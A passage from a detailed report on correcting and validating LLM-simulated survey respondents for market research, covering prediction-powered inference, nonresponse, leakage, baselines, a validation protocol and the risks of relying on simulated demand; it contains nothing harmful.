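The variance becomes [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n. It is lowest when λ = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S), and putting that value back in gives

[Var(Y) − Cov(Y, S)² / Var(S)] / n = Var(Y) (1 − r²) / n,

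where r is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones. So n people with simulated answers are worth n / (1 − r²) people without them.

| Correlation r | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 520 |
| 0.5 | about 670 |
| 0.7 | about 980 |
| 0.9 | about 2,600 |

The Columbia twins achieved a correlation of about 0.2, and twins of that quality would save a firm about 20 interviews in 500. Halving the number of interviews would take a correlation of about 0.7. These figures assume an unlimited simulated panel, but 10,000 simulated answers would work nearly as well. At a correlation of 0.7, they would make 500 interviews about as precise as 940 interviews alone.

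The formula depends only on the correlation r, not on how close the simulated average is to the human one. This reverses the usual judgment of which simulation is better. In the earlier example of six shoppers rating a tea, set A of the twins had the right average but no correlation with the shoppers, so it would add nothing to a human survey. Set B was two points too low for everyone, but it could be corrected perfectly, since a single paired answer would reveal the error.

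Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found the same thing in real data, using 68 repeated questions from Twin-2K-500 and excluding the grocery prices. In experiments such as guessing the number of African countries in the United Nations, the twins were fairly accurate, and this kind of task ranked fourth of 14 for accuracy. But the best weight for the twins' answers was 0.01, because they did not help predict which people would guess high or low.

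For 26 of the 68 questions, the best weight was zero. The unweighted method would have raised the variance by about 12% on average. With the best weights, Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced the squared error by 3.6% compared with a survey of people alone. In a large 2024 political survey, with answers simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reduction was 1.5%.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced error more by changing how many people answered each question. The number of people who answer each question should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction. If that variance is 0.04 for one question and 0.16 for another, the second needs twice as many people. With 600 answers to collect, a split of 200 and 400 gives a total squared error 10% lower than 300 each. A firm doesn't know these variances in advance, so they predicted them from the wording of the questions, using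 older questions that both people and a model had answered. The reduction in error rose to 11.4% in the first dataset and 10.5% in the second.

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published a square-root rule for allocating survey samples that uses only the variance of human answers. The new rule did better than Neyman's, but the simulated answers removed so little variance that most of the gain probably comes from assigning human respondents to the harder questions rather than from the simulation.

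### A hundred people and four ways to simulate the rest

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three American survey questions. These covered how many calories people had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of their rulings. Four models, including GPT-4o mini, simulated the respondents using demographics alone, personas based on past answers, or one of two kinds of fine-tuning. The simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method, and by 3% to 5% after correction with 100 human answers.

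The answers from the 100 people alone would have given a fairly accurate average. Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulated answers average weights between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of each corrected estimate was the human average. A fairer measure of the simulation's value is how many extra people it was worth. Across the three questions, it was worth between 1 and 7 extra people per 100, depending on the method, with a best case of 14 for the calorie question. With a weight of 1, the simulated answers made the estimates worse, as if about a third or more of the people had never replied.

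An earlier version of Tigre and Souto's method appeared to reduce the error by as much as 99%. They later noticed that the term meant to correct the simulated answers cancelled out of the formula, and that most of the result had come from the human sample. Any claim that a small human sample corrected a simulation needs a comparison with the human sample alone.

A firm can also use some of its human answers to fine-tune the model. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but less accurate, and the results more erratic. The researchers advise using most of the answers for correction, unless the firm wants a good model for follow-up questions rather than a single good estimate.

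### One correction for everyone

The standard correction adjusts the overall average, and it can make the estimates for particular groups worse. Suppose half a shop's customers are women, and a model predicts that 60% of the women and 60% of the men will buy a shampoo. In reality, 60% of the women would buy it and 40% of the men. A paired sample shows that the overall figure should be 50%, so the firm subtracts 10 points from every estimate. The overall figure is now right, and the estimate for men is 10 points too high instead of 20, but the estimate for women, which was right before, is now 10 points too low.

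Krsteski and colleagues found this pattern in the calorie data. A correction based on the whole sample cut the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A firm selling mainly to women would have been better off without the correction, although it reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined.

The obvious remedy is to correct each group separately, which requires people from each group. If 100 paired customers fall into four equal segments, each segment has 25, and the standard error of its correction is about twice that of a correction based on the whole sample. Firms most want simulation to save them money on small segments, which also have the fewest people available to correct it.

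The correction also leaves the simulated answers unchanged. It produces a better average, but a firm that reads the answers to learn why customers dislike a shampoo is reading text as biased as before.

### The wrong people and the wrong answers

In the shampoo example, the panel had the right mix of men and women, but the men's answers were wrong. Tigre and Souto distinguish this kind of error from having the wrong people on the panel. Their case is a company that sells household products directly to customers. The figures below are invented to fit it.

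| Customers | Share of real customers | Share of simulated panel | Would really buy | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and urban | 30% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The simulated panel predicts that 44% of customers will buy, and the true figure is 26%. The company knows from its records that only 30% of its customers are young and urban, so it can weight young urban customers and everyone else in their real proportions, which lowers the prediction to 32%. The last 6 points of error remain because the model overstates how much young urban customers like the product, and reweighting doesn't change the simulated answers.

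Giving the personas real people's demographics removes the first kind of error before the simulation starts. Tigre and Souto analysed simulated respondents matched to real participants in the American National Election Study and found that about 97% of the error came from the answers. The simulated Democrats rated the Democratic Party almost 19 points too low on a 100-point scale, while the simulated Republicans rated it 3 points too high, so no single correction would have worked for both groups.

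Of the three checks Tigre and Souto suggest, the first and cheapest compares the panel's profiles with the firm's customer records. If, after reweighting, 10,000 simulated profiles carry only as much information as 100, the panel is too different from the customers to be useful. The second check runs the same personas through several models and compares how the models rank the customer segments. If the rankings disagree completely, they probably reflect the models' own quirks.

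The third check compares simulated answers with human ones. For each segment, the firm measures how much human answers rise when simulated answers rise by one point. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope outside 0.5 to 1.5 is a warning. The firm then decides whether to trust the panel for that segment, correct it or abandon it. The first two checks can only rule a panel out, so no firm should trust one without some human answers to the question at hand.

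In the worked example, a company tests a biodegradable cleaning product and surveys 200 real customers. The slope is 1.12 for young urban women, so the company trusts their simulated answers. It is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, so the company should correct theirs. It is 0.48 for rural women over 55, so the company should rely on the survey alone for that group.

The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and with 200 people spread over several segments, slopes of 0.48 and 0.73 may not be reliably different. The slope also doesn't detect a constant error. The tea twins that were two points too low for everyone have a slope of exactly 1, so they would pass this check and still mislead a firm that used their average. The slope is the same quantity as the best weight λ in prediction-powered inference. That method would give a segment with a slope of 0.48 roughly half weight, which makes better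 use of the simulated answers than dropping them.

On the Twin-2K-500 grocery questions, the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 in every age, income and ethnic group, and Tigre and Souto would trust the twins on these questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.86 between people's and twins' purchases, compared with about 0.39 on a classic reasoning puzzle. If the 0.86 held for one product at one price, combining 500 people's answers with the twins' would give about as much precision as surveying 1,900 people. But when Tigre and Souto treated high-income shoppers as a separate target market, the slopes fell below 0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the good result for the same income groups in the full sample, so a firm should check the twins' accuracy in the segment it plans to sell to.

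### When the people who answer are different

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the paired customers are a random sample. In practice a firm invites people and some of them don't reply. Tigre and Souto handle this with an established method from survey statistics, which needs a complete list of everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. For each person on the list, the firm predicts an answer P, with the simulated answer as one of the inputs, and estimates the probability π that the person would reply. The estimate is the average over the whole list of

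P + (Y − P) / π,

where the second part counts only for people who replied. If older customers reply one time in ten, each older customer's gap counts ten times, to stand in for the nine who stayed silent.

The method's estimate is right on average if either the predicted answers or the reply probabilities are right. Tigre and Souto tested this on artificial data with up to 2,000 runs for each combination of settings. When at least one of the two was right, the average error was below 0.03. But when the reply probabilities were wrong, the 95% confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. When both were wrong, the method usually failed outright.

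The method also failed when the decision to reply depended on the answer itself, no matter what else the firm got right. Suppose a company invites 1,000 customers to rate a new gadget, and 300 of them would buy it. If 40% of the would-be buyers reply and 20% of the others do, the company hears from 120 buyers and 140 non-buyers, and concludes that 46% would buy instead of 30%. If the two groups look the same in the customer records, the company can't detect the problem from its data. In the artificial data, the average error in these cases was about 0.23, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value.

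Tigre and Souto repeated the test on real answers by hiding some of them. When the chance of a reply depended only on facts in the records, the error in the grocery purchase rate was at most 0.04 percentage points. When the chance of a reply depended on the purchases themselves, the error was 1.8 points, and only 4% of the intervals contained the true rate. An error of 1.8 points is small for many decisions, but the method does not detect it. This is a serious concern for product research, because people who like a product are often more willing to answer questions about it.

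### Learning how people differ from the model

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, correct every simulated choice separately, because a conjoint study produces many estimates and correcting one average isn't enough. Some people and the language model answer the same questions, and the researchers fit a statistical model that predicts how likely a person is to pick each option, given the features and the language model's pick. The language model then answers many more questions, and the statistical model turns each simulated pick into probabilities for what a person would have chosen. Finally, the researchers fit the usual logit model to those probabilities.

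An example with one product and no features shows how correcting simulated answers differs from pooling them with human ones. Suppose simulated consumers buy the product 80% of the time, and people make the same decision in 70% of cases, whether the simulated decision is to buy or not. The true share of buyers is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If a firm pools 50 human answers with 1,000 simulated ones, it will estimate about 79%, and adding more simulated answers will only bring the estimate closer to 80%. If it first uses the human answers to estimate the 70% match rate, it can recover the 62%.

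Wang and colleagues tested the method on a July 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. With the correction, they needed 24.9% to 79.8% fewer human choices to reach the same accuracy. GPT-4o gave the best results when it reasoned step by step. The method also performed well in a second study, of sports cars. Pooling human and simulated choices without correction did not reduce the number of human choices needed, and with most models accuracy fell as the share of simulated data grew.

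The larger savings need some caution. For a simple average, saving 80% of the people would take a correlation of about 0.9, and the model's correlation on these data was far lower. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* reports that the model's picks matched people's only 54% of the time, and that methods based on prediction-powered inference gained little from them. That paper's own method uses the model's whole written answer instead of just the pick. Wang and colleagues started with only 50 to 200 human choices to estimate ten or more coefficients. Estimates from so few choices are very noisy, so almost any sensible extra structure can improve them, and the gain may be much smaller in a conjoint study with thousands of choices.

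Their method also assumes that the statistical model linking human and simulated choices has the right form, which prediction-powered inference doesn't require. And they left out respondents who refused every vaccine, because many public chatbots won't refuse vaccines. The results therefore cover which vaccine people prefer, but not how many would refuse them all.

### A tenth of the country

*Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by seven researchers, four of them at Amazon, applied the same idea to online shopping at a much larger scale. In a conjoint study, customers chose between online shops with different delivery terms and a physical shop. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same options and used 10% of the human answers about one product to learn the correction. Compared with using that 10% alone, the corrected choices reduced the average percentage error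 in the demand estimates by 16.6 percentage points. Pooling the 10% with uncorrected simulated choices reduced it by 8.4 points, and the uncorrected choices alone were no more accurate than the 10%.

The second test used a regional experiment in which a shop added new features to its fast delivery options in some parts of the United States but not others. The share of orders sent by same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues asked whether data from a tenth of the 906 areas would have been enough. They simulated more than 17,000 shoppers choosing delivery options for real past orders. They then weighted the simulated choices to match the real shares in a tenth of the areas, and used the same weighting rule to predict the shares in the rest.

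| Source | Effect on same-day delivery (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Experiment in all areas | −60 ± 8 |
| Experiment in a tenth of the areas | −57 ± 27 |
| Weighted simulation, remaining areas | −65 ± 10 |
| Alternative correction, remaining areas | −39 ± 9 |

The weighted simulation came close to the real result, but the data from a tenth of the areas came slightly closer on its own. Adding the simulation narrowed the margin from 27 to 10, which would otherwise take about seven times as many areas. However, the margin reflects only the chance involved in choosing areas and simulated shoppers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out errors in the correction model itself. Those errors can be large. The alternative correction in the last row used the same simulated choices and human data and had an equally narrow margin, but it missed the true effect by 21 points. A firm that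 had run the experiment in only a tenth of the areas would have had two different estimates, both with narrow margins, and little basis for choosing between them.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to real outcomes, whereas ordinary reweighting uses population shares. By counting the more realistic simulated shoppers more heavily, the weights can correct for wrong answers as well as an unrepresentative mix of shoppers. They can't add behaviour that none of the simulated shoppers show. The researchers also found it harder to predict later periods than other regions, which is a problem for firms that want to reuse an old correction.

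### Prices from corrected demand

A price decision needs the whole demand curve, and *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* corrects one with past sales. The researchers took 100 pairs of trousers that H&M sold online in 2018 and 2019 and grouped real customers into 50 personas. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each persona was to buy each product at several prices. The researchers then used daily sales of 60 of the products to fit three things: how much each persona counts, how many potential customers never buy, and a formula that rescales the model's probabilities,

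log-odds after correction = a + b × log-odds before correction.

Changing a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing b stretches or shrinks the differences between them, but their order stays the same. In the earlier jeans example, the model gave the persona a 95% chance of buying at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. With invented values of a = −4 and b = 0.5, those become 7.4% and 2.4%, which are much more plausible for people browsing a website. The price response also changes, because sales now fall by two thirds between the two prices instead of by one third. The price elasticity therefore depends heavily on the past sales, and the simulation mainly supplies the order of the products and personas. H&M chose those past prices for reasons that may themselves have affected demand, which could distort the correction.

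On the 40 products the researchers had held back, the corrected simulation missed daily sales by 1.38 items on average. Without the rescaling, it missed by 1.44. A model that used numerical summaries of the product pictures and descriptions, with no simulated answers, also missed by 1.44, and a simpler model without personas missed by 1.46. The corrected simulation therefore improved on ordinary methods, but only by about 4–5%.

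The researchers also report that fewer than three observations per product were enough to find prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. In that test, however, the "true" demand came from their own corrected simulation, which they fitted to the first 60 products. The result shows that the method can learn quickly when customers behave as it assumes, but not whether H&M would have earned more by charging the recommended prices.

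## What a validity test has to show

H&M could settle that only by charging the prices, and firms turn to simulation partly to avoid such trials. Instead they compare simulated and human answers to questions that people have already answered, and infer how accurate the simulation will be on new questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "validate-then-simulate". Its weakness is that the answers can match on the old questions for reasons that don't apply to the new ones.

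### The decision, the customers and the margin

A firm should first write down the decision, the customers it concerns and the largest error it could tolerate. Choosing five of 30 shampoo ideas requires only ranking them correctly, while setting a price requires knowing what share of customers would buy at each price. The firm needs to specify the customers because a model's training text doesn't represent any defined population, as Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*.

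The tolerable error determines how many people the firm has to survey. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate the number in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* for experiments that compare two groups, such as shoppers who see an old label and shoppers who see a new one. A simulation passes their test if the 90% confidence interval for the gap between the simulated and human effects lies entirely within a margin that the researchers set beforehand. The survey needs more than about 540 people in each group for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, and more than about 136 for a margin of 0.2. In a smaller survey, even a perfect simulation fails because the human result is too uncertain, and adding simulated shoppers doesn't help.

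### Ceilings and baselines

An accuracy score means little until the firm knows what people and simple methods would score on the same test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured both. They had 37 language models fill in a questionnaire about work in place of 100 Lithuanian employees, and combined six measures of realism into one score. The best model scored 0.81, and the employees' real answers scored 0.89, the ceiling. A standard statistical method, fitted to other employees' answers without any language model, scored 0.82. A firm that already had those other employees' answers would have gained nothing from the language model.

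Scores such as correlation attainment have a built-in ceiling. For other measures, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) recommends comparing the simulated sample with a second human sample of the same size.

A validity test should compare the panel with methods the firm could use instead. If the panel does no better than the same model without personas, the personas add nothing. If it does no better than personas with only demographic facts, the firm can skip the long survey behind its digital twins. Comparing the panel with a forecast from past sales of similar products shows whether the firm needs a language model at all. Comparing it with a product manager's guess, written down before anyone sees the results, shows whether it adds to what the firm already knew. The panel has some chance of beating the manager, since *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that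 GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters in predicting the results of survey experiments.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) compares language models with ordinary algorithms using an equivalent sample size, the number of human answers an algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model. The Columbia twins matched the correlation of an algorithm trained on about 180 people. A firm can weigh that result against the price of surveying 180 customers.

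Tests of treatment effects need one more baseline, a program that always predicts no effect. Suppose a new label is estimated to raise people's purchase intent by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and the firm accepts prediction errors of up to 0.2. The program's error could plausibly be as large as 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05, or 0.13. That is below 0.2, so the program passes the test without any information about the label.

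Shao and colleagues compared a baseline that always predicts no effect with GPT-4's predictions of 70 American survey experiments from the study by Hewitt and colleagues. With a margin of 0.2, GPT-4 passed 58 of 156 comparisons and the baseline passed 72. GPT-4's predictions did contain information, because it passed 16 comparisons that the baseline failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatments would have passed fewer than two of these. But the baseline also passed the other 42, so they are not evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments as people do.

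In an earlier, preregistered part of the study, they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The message barely changed what people intended to do. The model passed three of four tests on those intentions, all of which the no-effect guess also passed. In one experiment, the message clearly changed people's beliefs about what others think, by 0.351 standard deviations. The simulated change was 0.065, less than a fifth as large.

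### How many products to test

Many validity claims rest on a correlation between simulated and human ratings of a set of product concepts. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 across 20 concepts. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which chance errors are about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.867,

with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/√17 or 0.243 for 20 concepts. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.39 to 1.34. Converted back, it runs from a correlation of about 0.37 to one of about 0.87.

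| Concepts tested | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 | How often the panel would pick the better of two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 62% to 84% |
| 57 | 0.54 to 0.81 | 68% to 80% |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 71% to 77% |

With 20 concepts, the firm can't tell a fairly good panel from one that is only a little better than a coin toss. Having more people rate each concept wouldn't help much. BCG's *Want Consumer Insights Faster?* advises running simulated and human studies side by side in two or three product categories, with a check on behaviour such as a sales pilot. This is sensible, but with ten concepts in each category, the interval would be nearly as wide as the one in the first row.

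### Spread, combinations and segments

The test should cover the spread of answers as well as the average. In the Lithuanian study, a real person's answers typically varied by 1.19 points across the questionnaire, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a statistical model on simulated answers and used it to predict real people's answers. Its predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone, whereas the same method trained on human answers explained 28% of the variation.

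For bundles and customer segments, the test also has to cover how answers to different questions are related. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found that a model fine-tuned on one question at a time could match how many people chose each answer but lose most of the relationships between answers.

Errors that differ between groups do the most damage. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which predictions were right 90% of the time. When researchers used them in a regression in place of human data, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to the variables in the regression. A firm should therefore compare simulated and human answers within each segment it plans to treat separately, then decide whether to trust, correct or abandon the panel for that segment, as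 Tigre and Souto suggest.

### The profit lost by following the simulation

*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulation by the decision it leads to. The method finds the price that would earn the most from the simulated customers, calculates what that price would earn from the real ones, and divides by the most that any price could earn from them. In the earlier example of ten buyers and a product that costs 4 to make, the simulation led the seller to earn 24 instead of 36, a score of 67%.

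One score can be luck, so Baek and colleagues vary the cost and report the worst result as well as the average. The same ten buyers show why:

| Cost per unit | Best price | Best profit | Price from the simulation | Profit at that price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 12 | 36 | 56% |
| 4 | 10 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 67% |
| 9 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 90% |

The simulated customers are equally wrong in all three rows. At a cost of 9 the error happens to do little harm, so a vendor who tested only that case could advertise a 90% score.

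A simulation can do better on this kind of score even when it does worse on ordinary accuracy measures. Baek and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate how 600 Japanese respondents would rank ten kinds of sushi, then used the rankings to choose which kinds to offer. Random rankings were closer to the real ones than GPT-4o's were, by a common measure of distance between sets of rankings. Yet the selection based on GPT-4o's rankings pleased the real respondents more than the one based on random rankings. The rankings of just 15 real people did better than most versions of the simulation.

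One pricing test used auction bids for cocoa products in the Philippines. Prices based on GPT-4o's answers earned more than prices based on random bids, but when costs were high they earned no more than prices based on a small number of real bids. The researchers had also told the model the range of the real bids. Much of its advantage over random bids came from naming figures that end in 0 or 5, as people tend to do.

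Huang and colleagues used simulated answers about small treats to set both price and stock, then calculated the profit from 97 people whose answers they had held back. A model without fine-tuning overestimated demand and left about 880 units unsold for every 1,000 prospective customers. Their own fine-tuned method earned the most, but its lead over a simpler fine-tuned method could have been due to chance. The profits are rough estimates because the researchers used what people had paid on their last purchase as a stand-in for the most they would pay.

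### Leakage

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" to mean any feature of a test that lets a model use information it shouldn't have. The simplest case is contamination, where the training data include the test itself.

Famous products and public datasets are the most likely to have leaked into a model's training data. The H&M sales in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* date from 2018 and 2019, and H&M released them for a public data-science competition in 2022. GPT-5-mini, which simulated the customers, is a 2025 model. It probably hasn't memorised the daily sales of a particular pair of trousers, but its training data may have included analyses of the dataset or information about which styles sold well. The sushi rankings are also public.

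The H&M prompt told the model it was a customer in 2018–2019, but such instructions don't remove what a model learned about later years. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used forecasting questions to compare models told to ignore an outcome with models that didn't know it, and found that the instruction was no substitute for not knowing.

Researchers can test directly what a model has memorised. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could recite at most 4.7% of their questionnaire word for word, and models that recited more didn't score higher. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the climate experiments in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the key published figure. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may have learned the gist of a finding without being able to quote it.

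The cleanest test uses products that went on sale after the model's training cut-off date. The model then has to work from the description, as it would with a firm's own new product. Companies that sell the strongest models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually have only the cut-off date to judge what a model could have seen. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model can look up reviews.

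Few researchers have run such a test. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human subjects found only one that used new scenarios, the study by Hewitt and colleagues. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that GPT-4's predictions in that study correlated at 0.85 with the results of the survey experiments, and that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that its training data couldn't have included. Memory therefore doesn't explain that result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that memory explained part of language models' success in forecasting how much companies would invest. That part disappeared for periods after the training cut-off, but some predictive power remained.

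In consumer research, the nearest equivalents are the Columbia team's 19 new studies, Colgate-Palmolive's unpublished concept tests and Shopify's records of its own customers' A/B tests. None of them tracks a new product's sales at different prices, which would be needed to support a claim about pricing. A firm could run this test itself with, say, 30 products launched before the model's training cut-off and 30 similar ones launched after it. If the panel does much better on the older products, the difference is a rough measure of leakage, since truly new products may also be harder to predict.

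A simulated shopper can also know more than a real one, and testing with products launched after the cut-off doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) calls the problem knowledge leakage and describes it as a source of error that comparisons with real users don't separate from other errors. A likely example is the GPT-5 coffee drinkers, who had all heard of Starbucks when 9% of real people hadn't. Asking the panel which brands it knows and comparing its answers with real people's would reveal the problem.

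### Many prompts, one reported result

Each new version of a human survey costs money, but a researcher can try a hundred prompts on a model in an afternoon and report only the best, which inflates the reported correlation with human ratings. Suppose ten prompts each have a true correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would typically show a correlation of about 0.72 on a test of 20 concepts, by luck alone. Prompts for the same model share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every extra model and setting the researcher tries.

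Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing the scoring rule. With the margin fixed at 0.2, a simulation that ignored the treatments should beat the no-effect guess on fewer than two of the 156 comparisons from the survey experiments. Shao and colleagues calculated that this number would rise to about 49 if researchers could choose a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions.

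Sarstedt and colleagues accept prompt changes that make the model answer in the right format, but never changes made to get a particular answer. They compare the second kind of change to p-hacking, rerunning an analysis until the result is statistically significant.

Preregistration, which means filing the plan before collecting the data, is the usual remedy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their measures, and the weight of each in the total score, before querying a model. But a registered plan is weaker protection here than in research with people, because nobody can check whether the builder ran the simulation privately first. It is much safer to freeze the prompts, settings and model version before collecting the human answers. If the human answers already exist, someone other than the builder should hold them.

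Hullman and colleagues describe another safeguard, which Manning and Horton used in 2025. The researchers first define every case of interest, for example 40 products at 11 prices, or 440 cases. They put a random sample of these to people, use half of the sample to choose the best prompt and score that prompt on the other half. The score is a fair estimate for all 440 cases even if the model has memorised some of them, because memorised cases appear in the scoring half at the same rate, on average, as in the full set. The score may not hold for products outside the original 40.

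### When the model changes

Newer models don't reliably match human answers better than older ones. For a laptop with a built-in projector, GPT-4o's valuation was roughly the same as the human one, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's was three times as high. But in Horton and colleagues' lottery test, the answers of the two older, weaker models were closer to people's than those of the three stronger models.

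The largest study of the question is Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of behavioural experiments. For each response, they measured the probability a model gave to what the person did. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict the next word of a text, with post-trained versions of the same models, which have also learned to follow instructions, reason or interpret images.

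Base models predicted people better than their instruction-following versions in almost every comparison, across three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo). In the Qwen family, the gap widened from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models had learned from human text. This explanation fits the excessive rationality of the Columbia twins.

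These effects are small, and they come from laboratory tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word, so they are only indirect evidence about shopping. Adding facts about each participant, such as age and education, changed the predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations either way. Further training isn't always harmful, however. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of human experiments, predicted people better even on tasks outside its training data.

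A firm can't tell from a release date whether a new model will make its panel better or worse. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that one updated model gave almost the same answers as its predecessor, whereas GPT-6 Luna reproduced the correlations between people's answers much less well when it ran as a "decision model", which returns probabilities for the answers instead of writing text. A firm should therefore repeat the validity test when the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the format of the answers. It should also retest for a new category, for prices outside the tested range, or when events such as a recession may have changed how people shop. It can reuse the same human answers to spot a sudden change, but if it uses them to choose among models, it needs fresh ones to check the chosen model.

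### Published guidelines and a protocol

Sarstedt and colleagues provide the most detailed guidelines for marketing researchers. Their literature review covered 285 comparisons between simulated and human samples. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* (Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were similar in 24.9% of the comparisons, partly similar in 9.8% and different in 65.3%. Most of the models in these comparisons are now old.

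They see the most promise in work that a researcher can check independently, such as testing survey wording. For example, GPT-4 flagged that "I'm satisfied with the products and services of the company" asks about two things at once. For larger studies, they recommend adapting the model with extra data or examples, trying several models, and varying the wording and the order of the options. In one trial, DALL-E 3 rated an ornate chocolate wrapper as more complex than a plain one only when the plain one came first.

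They advise always comparing the average and spread of a simulated sample's answers with those of a human sample, and discarding any simulated sample whose answers don't vary. They warn against tuning the model so closely to one human sample that it fits no other. They would drop significance tests for very large simulated samples, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Researchers should also save every prompt, setting, model version and output.

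One piece of their advice conflicts with the test for leakage. They recommend keeping to topics that the training data cover well and avoiding narrow audiences, such as the users of a single brand. Simulations probably work better on those topics, but the training data are also most likely to contain the answers. A firm can follow this advice when it chooses what to simulate, but should still validate the panel on recent products. The 2024 checklist also omits simple baselines and lost profit.

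A firm could combine these recommendations in the following protocol:

1. Write down the decision, the customers it concerns, the range of prices or products, and the loss of profit that would make the simulation not worth using.
2. Choose at least 50 products or concepts, weak ones as well as strong ones, and include as many as possible that appeared after the model's cut-off date.
3. Fix the model version, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
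4. Record the baselines: the model without personas, the model with demographics only, a forecast from past sales, and the managers' own guesses.
5. Collect the human data after that. Use purchases at randomly chosen prices if the decision is about price, and recruit enough people to measure each segment and to compare one half of the sample with the other.
6. Score the panel and every baseline on the order of the products, the share of buyers at each price, the spread of answers, each segment, and the profit earned over a range of costs. Give a confidence interval for each score.
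7. Use the panel only for the decisions and segments where it clearly beats the best baseline, and correct it or rely on people for the rest.
8. Compare the first few real launches with the panel's forecasts, and repeat steps 3 to 6 whenever the model, the prompt or the market changes.

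## Risks of basing prices, products and policy on simulated demand

A firm that relies on an untested simulation risks its own money, but its errors can also affect competitors, customers, the people whose data was used to build the digital twins, and the public.

### Products that please the model

The most obvious danger is a wrong price, as with the seller who charged 12 because seven simulated consumers all gave that answer. Picking the best of many ideas makes such errors larger. Suppose a panel's score for an idea is its true appeal plus an error, each with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of ten ideas will typically score 2.2 points above average, but half of that lead is error. With 1,000 ideas, the winner will score about 4.6 points above average, but its true appeal will be only about 2.3 points above. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It affects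 human concept tests too, but few firms can afford to test 1,000 ideas on people.

Repeatedly rewriting one idea and keeping every change that raises its score is even riskier, because a change can raise the score by increasing the model's error without making the idea more appealing. The search could exploit models' known quirks, such as favouring an option labelled A, repeating the seller's own selling points, and rating ideas as less creative when they come from people. If a firm has one copy of a model write product descriptions and another copy judge them, it may end up with text that appeals more to models than to shoppers. The studies that found these quirks didn't follow a product to market, so they don't show how much money a firm would lose from such a search.

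The argument for simulating despite these risks is that a forecast only has to be better than the alternative. According to MIT Sloan, Horton sees market research as essentially a prediction problem and thinks organisations should simulate the effects of their decisions before making them. In the example above, the best of 1,000 ideas is still 1.2 points better than the best of ten, but the firm has to discount the winner's score before ordering stock and test the last few candidates on people. In Research Live's *Terms of engagement*, Hasdeep Sethi, who leads AI work at the research agency Strat7, calls synthetic data a complement to research with people, especially where a wrong decision would be costly.

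### Competitors who use the same model

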